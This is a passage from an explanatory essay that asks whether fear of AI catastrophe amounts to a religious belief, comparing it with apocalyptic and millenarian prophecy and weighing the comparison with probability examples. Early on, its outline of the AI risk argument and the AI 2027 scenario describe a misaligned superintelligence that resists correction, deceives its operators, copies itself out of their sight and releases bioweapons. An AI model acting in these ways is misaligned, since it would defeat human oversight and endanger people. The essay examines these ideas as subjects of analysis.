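# Is the fear of AI catastrophe a religious belief? The comparison with end-time prophecy and what it proves

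## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people who warn about artificial intelligence fear that it could destroy humanity. Some critics reply that this fear is a religious belief in secular form, which repeats old prophecies about the end of the world and is no more believable than they are. Technology executives, scholars of religion, conservative columnists and opponents of the technology industry have all made this comparison, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

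Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, criticised effective altruism on Fox News in September 2026. The movement tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and Sankar described it as the dominant culture of the AI laboratories. "This is really a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult," he said, according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He added that the movement's prophecies have "no rooting in a technical reality". On the CBS programme "Face the Nation", he criticised people who expect a utopia from AI as well as those who expect doom, and said that some in Silicon Valley treat the technology as a "machine god", according to International Business Times' *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking*.

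We will call this claim the religion comparison. It targets the AI risk argument, the argument that AI systems much more capable than people could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics often call people who think such a catastrophe is likely "doomers".

### The argument under attack

Advocates of the AI risk argument differ over its details. The steps below combine several versions that *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collected from interviews with podcast guests.

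1. Developers build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Progress may speed up on the way, because a system that can do AI research can help to build a better one.
2. The system is misaligned: it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. No one has a reliable method for giving it the right ones, and most possible goals have no place in them for people.
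3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. A misaligned system therefore has reason to resist correction.
4. People cannot correct it. A system that much more capable than its operators can deceive them, find holes in their security and copy itself to computers they do not watch.
5. The harm is total. The system displaces humanity or kills it.
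6. There is no second attempt. Engineers made other technologies safe by trial and error, and here the first serious error may be the last.

Critics of the argument recognise this outline. *The doomer delusion*, a column in The Blaze, gives nearly the same one and grants that the logic is at first sight "straightforward enough" before attacking it.

The best-known concrete version is "AI 2027", a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, retells its darker ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). A superintelligence waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then, in mid-2030, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons because the remaining humans are in its way. The project still expects the early steps soon.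 According to its November 2026 update, which Wennerberg (2026) summarises in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, an AI that can match the staff of an AI laboratory will arrive in 2027 on the present path.

Most advocates give the claim a probability well short of certainty. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027", has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, has put it at more than 10 per cent within the next decade.

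Each step of the argument depends on the others, so a critic can attack it at any step, and many do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, so that engineers can add guardrails as they go, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to keep rogue ones in check. Other guests in the interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied say that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection and that a designed machine will lack it. Any of these objections would defeat the argument if it were correct, and none of them mentions religion. The religion comparison is about the whole story, or the people who believe it, rather than any particular step.

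### Eschatology, apocalypse and millenarianism

Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the end of history, judgment and what follows. One example from American Protestantism is the Rapture, in which God lifts chosen believers to himself at the end of the world. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reported a debate in which Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the Rapture with the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that no one can foresee what comes after.

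The word "apocalypse" has two senses, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. In religious studies, an apocalypse is a revelation that the present order will soon end and a new one begin. The model is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, in which a seer named John has visions of plagues, war and judgment, and then of a new heaven and a new earth. In everyday speech, an apocalypse is any world-ending disaster, whether or not it was revealed beforehand or anything comes after it. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) uses the everyday sense. Its examples of apocalyptic language from industry leaders include testimony to the US Senate by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". His statement warns of serious harm but contains no revelation or new order. A critic who shows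 that AI warnings are apocalyptic in the everyday sense has shown only that they warn of something very bad.

Millenarianism is the expectation of a sudden, total and imminent change to a perfected world on earth. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. In 1534 a group of Anabaptists, radical Protestants who baptised adults, took over the German city of Münster, proclaimed it the New Jerusalem and waited for Christ to return. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that such movements looked forward to a permanent utopia, whereas the modern fears are only of destruction. The AI risk argument is not millenarian in the strict sense, since it ends with humanity dead or powerless. Some AI enthusiasts' predictions are closer to millenarianism. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, reads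 Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 as religious prophecy, with the lion lying down beside the lamb.

### Six arguments in one word

When critics call the fear of AI "religious" they may be making any of six arguments.

- *Likeness of form.* The story has the same shape as religious stories of the end. Singler argues this about forecasts of AI salvation as well as AI doom.
- *Historical origin.* The idea descends from religious thought. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces forecasts about AI to Jewish and Christian sources in his book *Apocalyptic AI*.
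- *Motive and group behaviour.* People believe it because it fills a need, serves an interest or wins approval from their circle. Sankar told CBS that AI researchers have filled a "God-shaped hole" with a machine, as The News' *Will AI beat cancer?* reports, and the investor Marc Andreessen has also spoken of a cult. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, comes from a very different political direction and argues that warnings of a rogue AI conceal the reactionary aims of the industrialists who issue them.
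- *Failed predecessors.* People have predicted the end many times and it has not come. Palladium's list runs through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.
- *Untestability.* No observation could count against the belief, so it is faith. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a neighbouring point in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026): forecasts of extinction are guesses, and they vary so widely because nobody knows.
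- *Infinite stakes.* If the possible loss is everything, then even a minute chance of it seems to justify any sacrifice. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal reasoned in this way about God, when he argued that a small chance of eternal happiness makes belief the better bet.

Speakers rarely keep these claims apart. In a few sentences on Fox News, Sankar said that the belief governs the culture of the laboratories (group behaviour), that its adherents were prophesying "since before AI was a thing" (origin), and that it lacks any technical basis (a complaint about evidence, close to the charge of untestability). Each claim needs its own proof. A historian could establish where the idea came from without settling whether it can be tested, and a psychologist's finding that believers enjoy belonging to a group would not change the record of earlier predictions. Palladium emphasizes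 the failed predecessors but also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately.

### How often people make the charge

*Why They Disagree* gives a rough count. Koçak and colleagues first posted it in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and others, from April 2018 to March 2026. They gave two language models summaries of what each guest said about AI's risks and impacts. Working separately, the models broke each opinion into what the paper calls a reasoning chain, made up of a conclusion and the premises supporting it, and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. A third model compared the two outputs and decided the final version. As a check, two doctoral students read 200 of the chains and accepted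 196 without reservation.

The interviews yielded 1,943 conclusions about the risks of AI. Of the 209 that concerned extinction and similar catastrophes, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the chains on each side by causal mechanism, which gave 38 groups for the optimists. One of these is the charge that the fear of AI catastrophe is religious. Roughly, the argument is that when worried people are asked how AI would kill everyone, they make up a mechanism without evidence. Religious belief works this way, according to the argument, so a new religion is emerging, and it does harm once it controls regulation.

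Only one chain, from one speaker, makes that argument. The counts for all 38 groups total 101, so the religion charge accounts for about 1 per cent of the optimistic reasoning on the subject.

That figure is a little low. Andreessen's chain also contains the word, since one of its premises, in the models' rendering, describes untestable claims as "unfalsifiable religious speculation". A more generous count would add two chains in which speakers call forecasts of doom invalid speculation, two in which they trace the fear to a century of robot fiction, and one in which the speaker attributes it to the status anxiety of clever men, for a total of six out of 101. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers in one chain each, is that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence. Eight chains rest on the claim that the danger is human misuse, and six on the claim that designed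 machines lack the drives of evolved animals. Guests who dismissed the risk mostly talked about machines and said little about the psychology of the people who worry.

One podcast is a narrow sample, though. Its guests have hours to explain themselves to an interviewer with technical training, and the method detects developed arguments but would miss a passing insult. The recordings also end six months before Sankar appeared on Fox News. The charge may well be far more common in opinion columns and on television, where nobody seems to have counted it.

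### What "undermine" can mean

If some part of the religion comparison is correct, what follows for the AI risk argument depends on which of three things the critic wants to show: that the argument's conclusion is false, that the people who believe it are not justified in believing it, or that outsiders may give those people's word less weight.

A critic can show that the conclusion is false only by showing that AI will not kill or disempower humanity, and facts about believers cannot show that by themselves. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, likewise argued in the debate with Singler that the dangers still need attention even if the language of AI catastrophe mirrors religious prophecy.

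Whether a belief is justified can vary from one person to another. Someone who accepts the argument because all her friends do may lack good reason to believe it, while a colleague who has worked through the six steps and examined the evidence for each does have good reason. A critic who shows that the first person's belief is unjustified has not shown that the colleague's is.

How much weight to give testimony is a more modest question, but it matters a lot in practice because most of the public cannot check the technical claims and has to decide whom to trust. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Hubinger backed him with his figure of more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists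 hardly asked where such claims come from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this complaint could matter. A listener initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. She hears a laboratory researcher's warning and judges that it is twice as probable if the danger is real as if it is not, which means the evidence has a likelihood ratio of two. Her odds double to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. Then she learns that researchers in that laboratory would voice the fear either way, because everyone around them does. The likelihood ratio drops to one, so the warning gives no information about the danger and she returns to 5 per cent.

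Even if a critic persuades a listener to give the researcher's word no weight, she has not been given a reason to lower her estimate of the danger to zero, because discrediting the researcher does not change the danger itself. She would also need separate grounds for discounting other witnesses, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers and who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". She might also consider who is offering reassurance. Sankar's company sells AI software to the US military and intelligence agencies, which is a reason to give his word less weight too, but not a reason to think he is wrong.

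## How predictions about AI resemble religious stories of the end

Robert Geraci made the most detailed case for the likeness from popular science books, and those he treats as central are full of hope. They are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Almost all writers in this genre reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci (2010) argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that they still tell the story found in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as Fourth Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, divide that story into four elements: a divided world, alienation from it, a glorious new world, and new bodies for the people who enter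 it.

The ancient texts divide the world into good and evil. In them, God is about to defeat the evil forces that make good people suffer in the present age. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide mind from body. They see the mind as the valuable part, and think biology holds it back while machines and software help it.

This division leads to alienation. Ancient believers felt alienated from a world that evil had spoiled, while Moravec and Kurzweil are unhappy with the human brain, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. In *Mind Children*, Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Both men think that creatures made of protein will never think as well as machines.

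Moravec and Kurzweil expect a new world soon. They predict that computer hardware will improve exponentially until machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and spreads through space. Moravec calls this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes that the universe will wake up. Geraci even finds a parallel to the two stages of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's *Robot*, people enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", rather like life in Eden, before they give up biology altogether.

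The fourth element is the closest match. In the ancient texts, sin has tainted human beings, so the saved receive glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds into machines and live for ever as software, at first with robot bodies, though Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". In their account the dead come back too, because both men hold that a person is a pattern rather than particular matter, so a sufficiently exact simulation of a dead person would be that person.

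Some writers in the genre depart from this, such as Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. But the match with Moravec and Kurzweil is hard to deny. Kurzweil himself describes the work as a "spiritual quest" and writes about the need for a new religion. Geraci sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. He argues that the public should be able to see and debate the theology in these books because they influence which research gets funded and how people receive robots.

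### From salvation to extinction

All four elements belong to a promise, so it is worth checking how many of them survive in the AI risk argument.

The division between mind and body does not carry over to the fear of AI catastrophe. The argument for that fear requires that a machine could plan and deceive at least as well as a person, which someone can accept without despising bodies or believing that minds can be uploaded. Alienation is reversed, since people who warn of extinction want ordinary human life to continue, even with our slow brains. The fear does not involve new bodies either. The forecast in the third element does carry over, namely that machine intelligence will soon outgrow ours and that history will run differently afterwards. Enthusiasts and worriers share that forecast but disagree about whether the change would be good. The writers Geraci studied call the transition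 inevitable and morally good. People who campaign against it must think it can be avoided, or they would have no reason to campaign.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council in the United States, Thelot (2026) tries to extend the comparison to warnings about AI. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories and matches each with a stage in the story about AI.

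1. *A soiled state.* People are disillusioned with a corrupt world. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are defective.
2. *Prophecy.* Someone foretells a cataclysm or a coming. In the AI version, the technology will free people from their mortal bodies.
3. *Tribulation.* Famine, war or collapse tests everyone. AI takes people's jobs and upends society.
4. *Existential risk.* Humanity's survival hangs in the balance. A misaligned superintelligence may end it.
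5. *Intervention.* God or a saviour steps in. A technologist solves the alignment problem.
6. *Utopia.* A perfect order begins. An aligned superintelligence brings abundance and a digital life without end.

Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of old, repressed anxieties.

The match looks complete because Thelot has combined the views of two groups. The first, second and last stages in the AI column come from enthusiasts like Kurzweil, and the fourth comes from people who fear what the enthusiasts are building. Someone who thinks human life is fine as it is, and that a superintelligence would probably end it, accepts the fourth stage and perhaps the third.

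The template also fits real dangers. Thelot's examples of the fourth and fifth stages include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out at the last second how to divert it. Asteroids do hit the earth, and one probably wiped out the dinosaurs. In 2022 NASA tested a way to divert them by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid, which changed its course. Planetary defence therefore fits the template, with a danger to everyone, a warning and a technical rescue, but nobody takes this as a reason to close the programme.

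There is a better case for extending the comparison to people who worry about AI. Many who accept the AI risk argument also think that a well-designed superintelligence would cure diseases and end poverty, so they imagine a heaven as well as a hell. At the debate that The Korea Daily reported, Beth Singler said that talk about AI imagines a new social order rising after the destruction. Geraci and Robinson summarise an earlier essay in which she traces both the hopes and the fears to anxiety. That may well be true of many believers, but the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on the hope that it could bring great benefits. If someone decided that well-behaved AI will never do more than speed up office work, it would still be an open question whether a much more capable system might one day misbehave.

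### Cohn's five marks

A checklist written for another purpose is a fairer test of the resemblance than one made to fit AI. The historian Norman Cohn wrote one for *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), his study of medieval sects that expected paradise. Millenarian movements, he said, picture a salvation that is collective (the faithful enjoy it as a group), terrestrial (it happens on this earth, not in heaven), imminent (it comes soon and suddenly), total (it makes life perfect, not just better) and miraculous (supernatural agents bring it about or help to).

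The Panacea Society is a good, relatively gentle Christian example. Mabel Barltrop and three followers started it in Bedford, England, in 1919, when they declared her the daughter of God. Its members, mostly well-off single women and widows, bought houses near hers because they believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. Geraci and Robinson report that the last member, Ruth Kline, spent most of her life waiting for Jesus to return and thought that some seventy earlier members were also waiting, on the planet Uranus. She died in 2012.

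| Cohn's mark of salvation | Panacea Society | Hopeful singularity | AI risk argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes. The members will live together with Jesus. | Mostly. Humanity enters the new age, though Thelot suspects that only the rich will. | No salvation. The harm reaches everyone. |
| Terrestrial | Yes. Eden is in Bedford. | Partly. It starts on earth and moves into cyberspace and outer space. | No salvation. The harm happens on earth. |
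| Imminent | Yes. Kline waited for it most of her life. | Yes. Kurzweil expects it within decades. | No salvation. Many advocates expect the harm soon, but the argument sets no date. |
| Total | Yes. Believers will live for ever. | Yes. Death and the limits of biology disappear. | No salvation. The harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control. |
| Miraculous | Yes. Jesus returns. | No, though in Geraci's reading evolution does the work that God used to do. | No. Engineers build the machine. |

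The Panaceans meet all five of Cohn's marks. The hopeful version of the singularity meets two fully and two in part, and it meets the fifth only if an unstoppable law of progress counts as a kind of miracle. The AI risk argument meets none, because the marks describe a salvation and the argument does not include one.

That strict reading may seem a little too convenient. A critic could replace "salvation" with "catastrophe", which would give the AI risk argument three marks, or four in the versions that expect disaster within a few years. But human extinction is collective, earthly and total by definition, so any forecast of it will score at least three, whether it concerns an asteroid, an engineered virus or a machine. The AI risk argument still lacks the miracle on either reading. A critic may still feel that superintelligence amounts to a miracle, and Thelot does describe it as "quasi-magical".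 That is a technical objection about whether anyone can build such a system, and an engineer is better placed to settle it than a historian of sects.

### Why extinction is a different kind of ending

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, gives a reason for the empty column. In *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people came to think that humanity could die out, he distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes a moral order. God judges the living and the dead, the wicked get what they deserve, and past suffering turns out to have had a purpose. Extinction kills good and bad people alike, without judgment, and ends all value because nobody is left for whom anything could matter.

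Some religious readers notice that the AI story has no saviour. Aleteia's *Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026) gives a Catholic answer to the warning by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. It compares his words to every apocalyptic warning ever made, and criticises such alarms for suggesting that the world is in chaos "with no one to save us".

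Which of the two endings an event counts as can depend on who is judging it. Hugo de Garis, another writer on Geraci's list, thinks it is morally good for machine life to succeed biological life. If people vanished and brilliant machines filled the galaxy, a writer like him could see history reaching its goal, which would make the event an apocalypse in the religious sense. Most people who warn about AI would see the same event as extinction, with only machines left running.

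One well-known AI story does have a judge in it. In 2010 a user of LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, by tormenting simulated copies of them. Readers named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the user and a mythical creature whose glance kills. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, banned discussion of it and said that the post had done some readers psychological harm. The story has a duty, a hell and an all-seeing power, so it fits the religion comparison closely, but it is not part of the AI risk argument. The basilisk is a benevolent system that punishes people for delaying the good it could do, which gives them a reason to build it sooner. The AI risk argument is about systems with the wrong goals, and most people who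 accept it want developers to slow down.

### How much a resemblance should change someone's mind

If a warning resembles a religious prophecy in some respect, how much less a listener should believe it depends on how often true warnings have the same feature. Critics seldom ask this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 warnings of disaster are true and 900 are false. A listener who knows nothing else about a warning should give it a 10 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that a feature shared by nearly all such warnings, such as the claim that enormous harm will follow unless people change course, appears in 90 per cent of the true ones (90) and 95 per cent of the false ones (855). Of the 945 warnings with the feature, 90 are true, or about 9.5 per cent. Learning that a warning has the feature should therefore lower the listener's estimate by only about half a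 percentage point.

A different feature might make a warning less credible. Suppose that 20 per cent of 100 true warnings and 60 per cent of 900 false ones come from people who claim to have learned the date of the disaster by private revelation. Then 20 true warnings and 540 false ones have this feature. Only 20 of those 560 warnings, or about 3.6 per cent, are true, so the listener has good reason to discount them.

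A missing feature can also make a warning more credible. Eighty true warnings and 360 false ones lack the second feature, so a listener who checks for it and does not find it should raise her estimate that the warning is true from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. A critic who counts a warning's religious features against it ought also to count the missing ones in its favour, including the miracle, which is on Cohn's list but absent from predictions about AI.

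A critic who finds two features like the private revelation might apply the same discount twice and arrive at about 1.2 per cent. That is correct only if the two features occur independently. In stories they usually occur together, because an author who includes a tribulation will probably include a rescue. If the second feature always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence and the answer stays at 3.6 per cent. Six matching stages are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent matches would be.

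All these percentages are made up, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody can collect a sample of true warnings of human extinction. The nearest substitute would be warnings of smaller disasters, such as eruptions, epidemics and financial crashes. A researcher could sort those into true and false and count how many of each sound like Revelation. Until someone does, we can't tell whether sounding like Revelation makes a warning less likely to be true.

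### Which resemblances a true warning would have anyway

Some features make a warning of AI catastrophe sound like prophecy but are no reason to doubt it, because a true warning of human extinction would share them. People giving such a warning would have to say that the harm will reach everyone, and they would be describing something without precedent, since humanity is still here. They would ask others to change course, possibly at great expense, and if the danger were close, they would say that time was short. They would probably be a minority at first, because nobody has to warn people about a danger they already accept.

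Other features are optional, in that a true warning could easily do without them:

- a reward for those who believe
- punishment for those who do not
- a date that comes from scripture or a vision
- an outcome that no human action can alter
- disgust with the world as it is
- a chosen few who alone can save everyone

When these turn up, a listener is entitled to become suspicious.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is some evidence that the promises of salvation are optional. In Japan, he says, people have tended to welcome robots without hoping to become them. When factories there first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature. Those attitudes grew out of Buddhism and Shinto, much as the dream of uploading grew out of Christianity and Judaism in Geraci's account. But a misaligned system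 would be no safer in Japan than in the United States. So religion can explain a good deal about what people hope to get from AI, but less about whether an AI system would do what its operators tell it.

Several of the optional features do appear among people who talk about AI danger. The most obvious is the idea of a chosen few. Thelot notes that the story often casts the technologist as the only person who can prevent the disaster, and Mint's *AI has a god problem* reports the discomfort of Christians who hear technology leaders suggest that AI is safe only in their own hands. The claim that "only we can build it safely" deserves suspicion, but a listener can reject it and still take seriously the claim that AI is dangerous. Many people who accept the AI risk argument already reject that claim to special safety, and would like the same leaders to stop building AI.

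### The comparison with climate change

Climate scientists also warn of worldwide upheaval, and most educated people believe them. A critic who wants to dismiss warnings about AI because they resemble religious prophecy, but accept warnings about the climate, therefore has to find a difference between the two.

A critic can make a serious argument that religious stories have shaped forecasts of AI catastrophe but not forecasts of climate change. Climate scientists have made predictions that other people could check. A review of 17 projections of global temperature, some from the early 1970s, found that all 17 correctly forecast warming and that ten matched the observed rate. Climate scientists also describe a process with known causes, in which more carbon dioxide means more heat, year after year, with no moment when the ordinary rules stop applying. The AI story tends to have a single event,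 the machine's awakening, that divides history in two, as the Second Coming does. AI researchers also have a long record of promising too much. The critic concludes that governments should put climate change first.

Environmentalism also has an apocalyptic streak. In 1982, *Risk and Culture*, by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, compared environmental groups with religious sects, and placards at climate marches warn of the end of the world. If resembling religious prophecy makes warnings about AI less credible, it should do the same to environmental warnings. The critic can answer that AI stories share specific ideas as well as a tone with Christian ones, including a virtual heaven and a remaking of the world in the image of a single being. But those are the beliefs of AI enthusiasts rather than predictions of catastrophe. Nor does suddenness show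 that a prediction is false, since a nuclear war would also be sudden.

A second reply is that theory sometimes comes before measurement. In the 1820s, Joseph Fourier worked out that the atmosphere keeps the earth warm, long before anyone had measured the warming that people cause. A reader of his who predicted that factories would one day heat the planet would have had no track record, but would have been right.

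The two warnings also differ in severity. Most climate scientists predict floods, heat and crop failures rather than human extinction, and the disasters they predict have begun. Extinction by AI would be worse, but it has not started. Some of the intermediate predictions about AI have come true, however. Computers beat the best human players at Go in 2016, sooner than many experts had expected.

Climate science has the stronger case because it has measured causes and tested forecasts, and the AI risk argument has much less of either. The critic's argument would be just as strong without any mention of heaven or the Second Coming, because a listener who has looked at the evidence learns nothing more from the resemblance to religion.

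### The hidden premise about religion

The argument from likeness also depends on a rarely stated premise, that religious beliefs about the end are unjustified. Without that premise, saying that the fear of AI catastrophe resembles a religious belief only describes the fear.

For people who believe in end-time prophecy, its resemblance to AI warnings can make those warnings more credible. A 2022 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*, found that about 40 per cent of American adults and 47 per cent of American Christians believe humanity is living in the end times. The Turkish newspaper also describes pastors in the United States who identify AI with the second beast of Revelation, a false prophet who gets people to worship the Antichrist. AI warnings can also strengthen belief in the prophecy. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor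 in South Carolina, told Mint that when people hear others predicting doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right.

Hutchinson's listeners make the critics' mistake in reverse. When they hear that engineers and Revelation both predict disaster, they believe Revelation more, while the critics believe the engineers less. Neither group has learned anything about computers, and their opposite reactions come mostly from what they already thought about religion.

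Singler objects to the premise for a different reason. In an interview with Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she says that people who talk about AI often treat religious practices such as prayer and ritual as irrational leftovers from an earlier stage of civilisation. She thinks "religion" should not be a dirty word, and that people who use it as one cut themselves off from thousands of years of conversation about the same large questions. Her research is one of the main supports for the religion comparison, but she does not use it to dismiss the warnings. At the debate with Croft, the former bishop, she said that the issue was how people choose to describe the danger of AI, not whether it exists. According to The Korea Daily, she has also argued that prophecies of doom always criticised the way people were living as well as forecasting the future, and that warnings about AI can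 do the same. In the Book of Jonah, for example, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall, its people mend their ways, and God spares the city.

Croft did not want anyone to dismiss the warnings as a modern myth when AI is already changing warfare, infrastructure, schools, medicine and personal relationships. He had dealt with AI in the House of Lords, and he complained that political leaders had failed for a decade to take the warnings seriously, while the technology spread faster than public discussion of it. Governments and prime ministers changed too often for Parliament to stay focused on it.

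The organisers seem to have started from a similar position. In *RMC Briefing*, which appears to announce the same event, Bowring (2026) mentions warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade and asks what part religion might play in addressing the threat. In *Efter apokalyptiska AI-uttalanden*, a report in the Swedish Christian newspaper Dagen, Rikard Roitto, a professor of biblical studies in Stockholm who also teaches about AI, similarly advises people neither to give in to fear nor to dismiss the danger. Scholars of apocalypse have no special knowledge of machine learning, so their caution is weak evidence that the danger is real. But they are experts on the resemblance to end-time prophecy, and Singler, Croft and Roitto do not treat it as a refutation of the warnings.

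A critic can still rescue the premise by narrowing it to say that predictions of an imminent end have a terrible record, rather than that all religious belief is unjustified. A devout Christian can accept this narrower claim without giving up anything. Aleteia itself says that nobody knows when or how the world will end. This is a much better argument, but instead of resemblance, it depends on how often such predictions have failed and whether the people who made them had the same kind of reasons as the people who worry about AI.

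## Whether religious origins discredit an idea

Some critics claim that forecasts about AI sound like prophecy because they descend from it. This is a stronger claim than resemblance, which could be accidental. On this view, an engineer who has never opened a Bible can hold a Christian belief about the end of history, learned from people who had forgotten where it came from. Historians can check whether the ideas were passed down this way. Even if they were, it isn't obvious why an idea's origin should make anyone doubt it, and philosophers have long argued about this.

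### From medieval theology to AI safety

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (Noema, February 2024), Moynihan finds ancient roots for the belief that intelligence must get rid of humanity to perfect itself. The Greek word for "perfect" is closely related to the word for "end", and another related word means to finish or to die. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a mind becomes perfect only by losing everything that makes it a separate person, and Christian writers applied this idea to the whole of history. Some believers were impatient for the end, like the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, who tried to become divine by throwing off moral rules, while others were wary, like Gregory of Nyssa, who warned in the fourth century against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. Moynihan sees the same split today between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to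 slow it down.

Moynihan's closest parallel to the fear of AI comes from late medieval arguments about God's power. Scholastic philosophers had described an orderly universe in which everything has a reason to be as it is. Some Muslim and Christian theologians objected that this limited God, who must have been free to make things differently. The Ashʿarite school of Islamic theology developed the objection, and the Franciscan William of Ockham took it to an extreme. Their God was an agent who could do anything to matter or minds and whose actions no one could predict by human standards. Theologians then distinguished God's "ordered" power, the way he has chosen to act, from his "absolute" power, everything he could do. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence.

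This is only a similarity. Moynihan does not name anyone in AI who took the idea from Ockham, and anyone who thinks hard about a very powerful agent will probably ask what would restrain it.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, believed that cosmic history was an unstoppable rise of intelligence and that technology was joining the earth into a kind of planetary brain. He thought intelligence would eventually have to leave the human body behind. He wrote that this required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and he compared the posthuman to a tumour that grows out of humanity and takes its place.

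Teilhard is linked to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology, through the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, knew Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book. In it, he said that the two men had been following parallel paths since their twenties, long before they met. Their friendship is well documented, but it is less clear that Huxley got the idea from Teilhard.

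The influences are much better documented from the late 1980s onward, because the people involved read each other's work, collaborated and wrote about it. A group of transhumanists in California who called themselves Extropians ran an email list in the 1990s, where people discussed uploading, space settlement and the singularity. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the AI risk argument to a wide audience. Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but later came to believe that such a machine would probably kill everyone.

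The fear of AI also has an older source outside these circles. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge quoted Good in the 1993 essay that made the singularity famous.

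The transhumanists inherited much of their fear of AI from people who worked on computers and control systems, and combined it with hopes of immortality that came from elsewhere. There is a good deal of theology in the history of those hopes, but the worry about control came mostly from engineers. Even so, Wiener named a later book after the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

### The TESCREAL bundle

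The best-known recent genealogy of these movements comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. They coined the term "TESCREAL" in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded. The letters stand for seven movements or sets of ideas:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the Extropians' programme of unlimited growth and posthuman life
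- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence
- cosmism, which looks forward to settling the universe
- rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics

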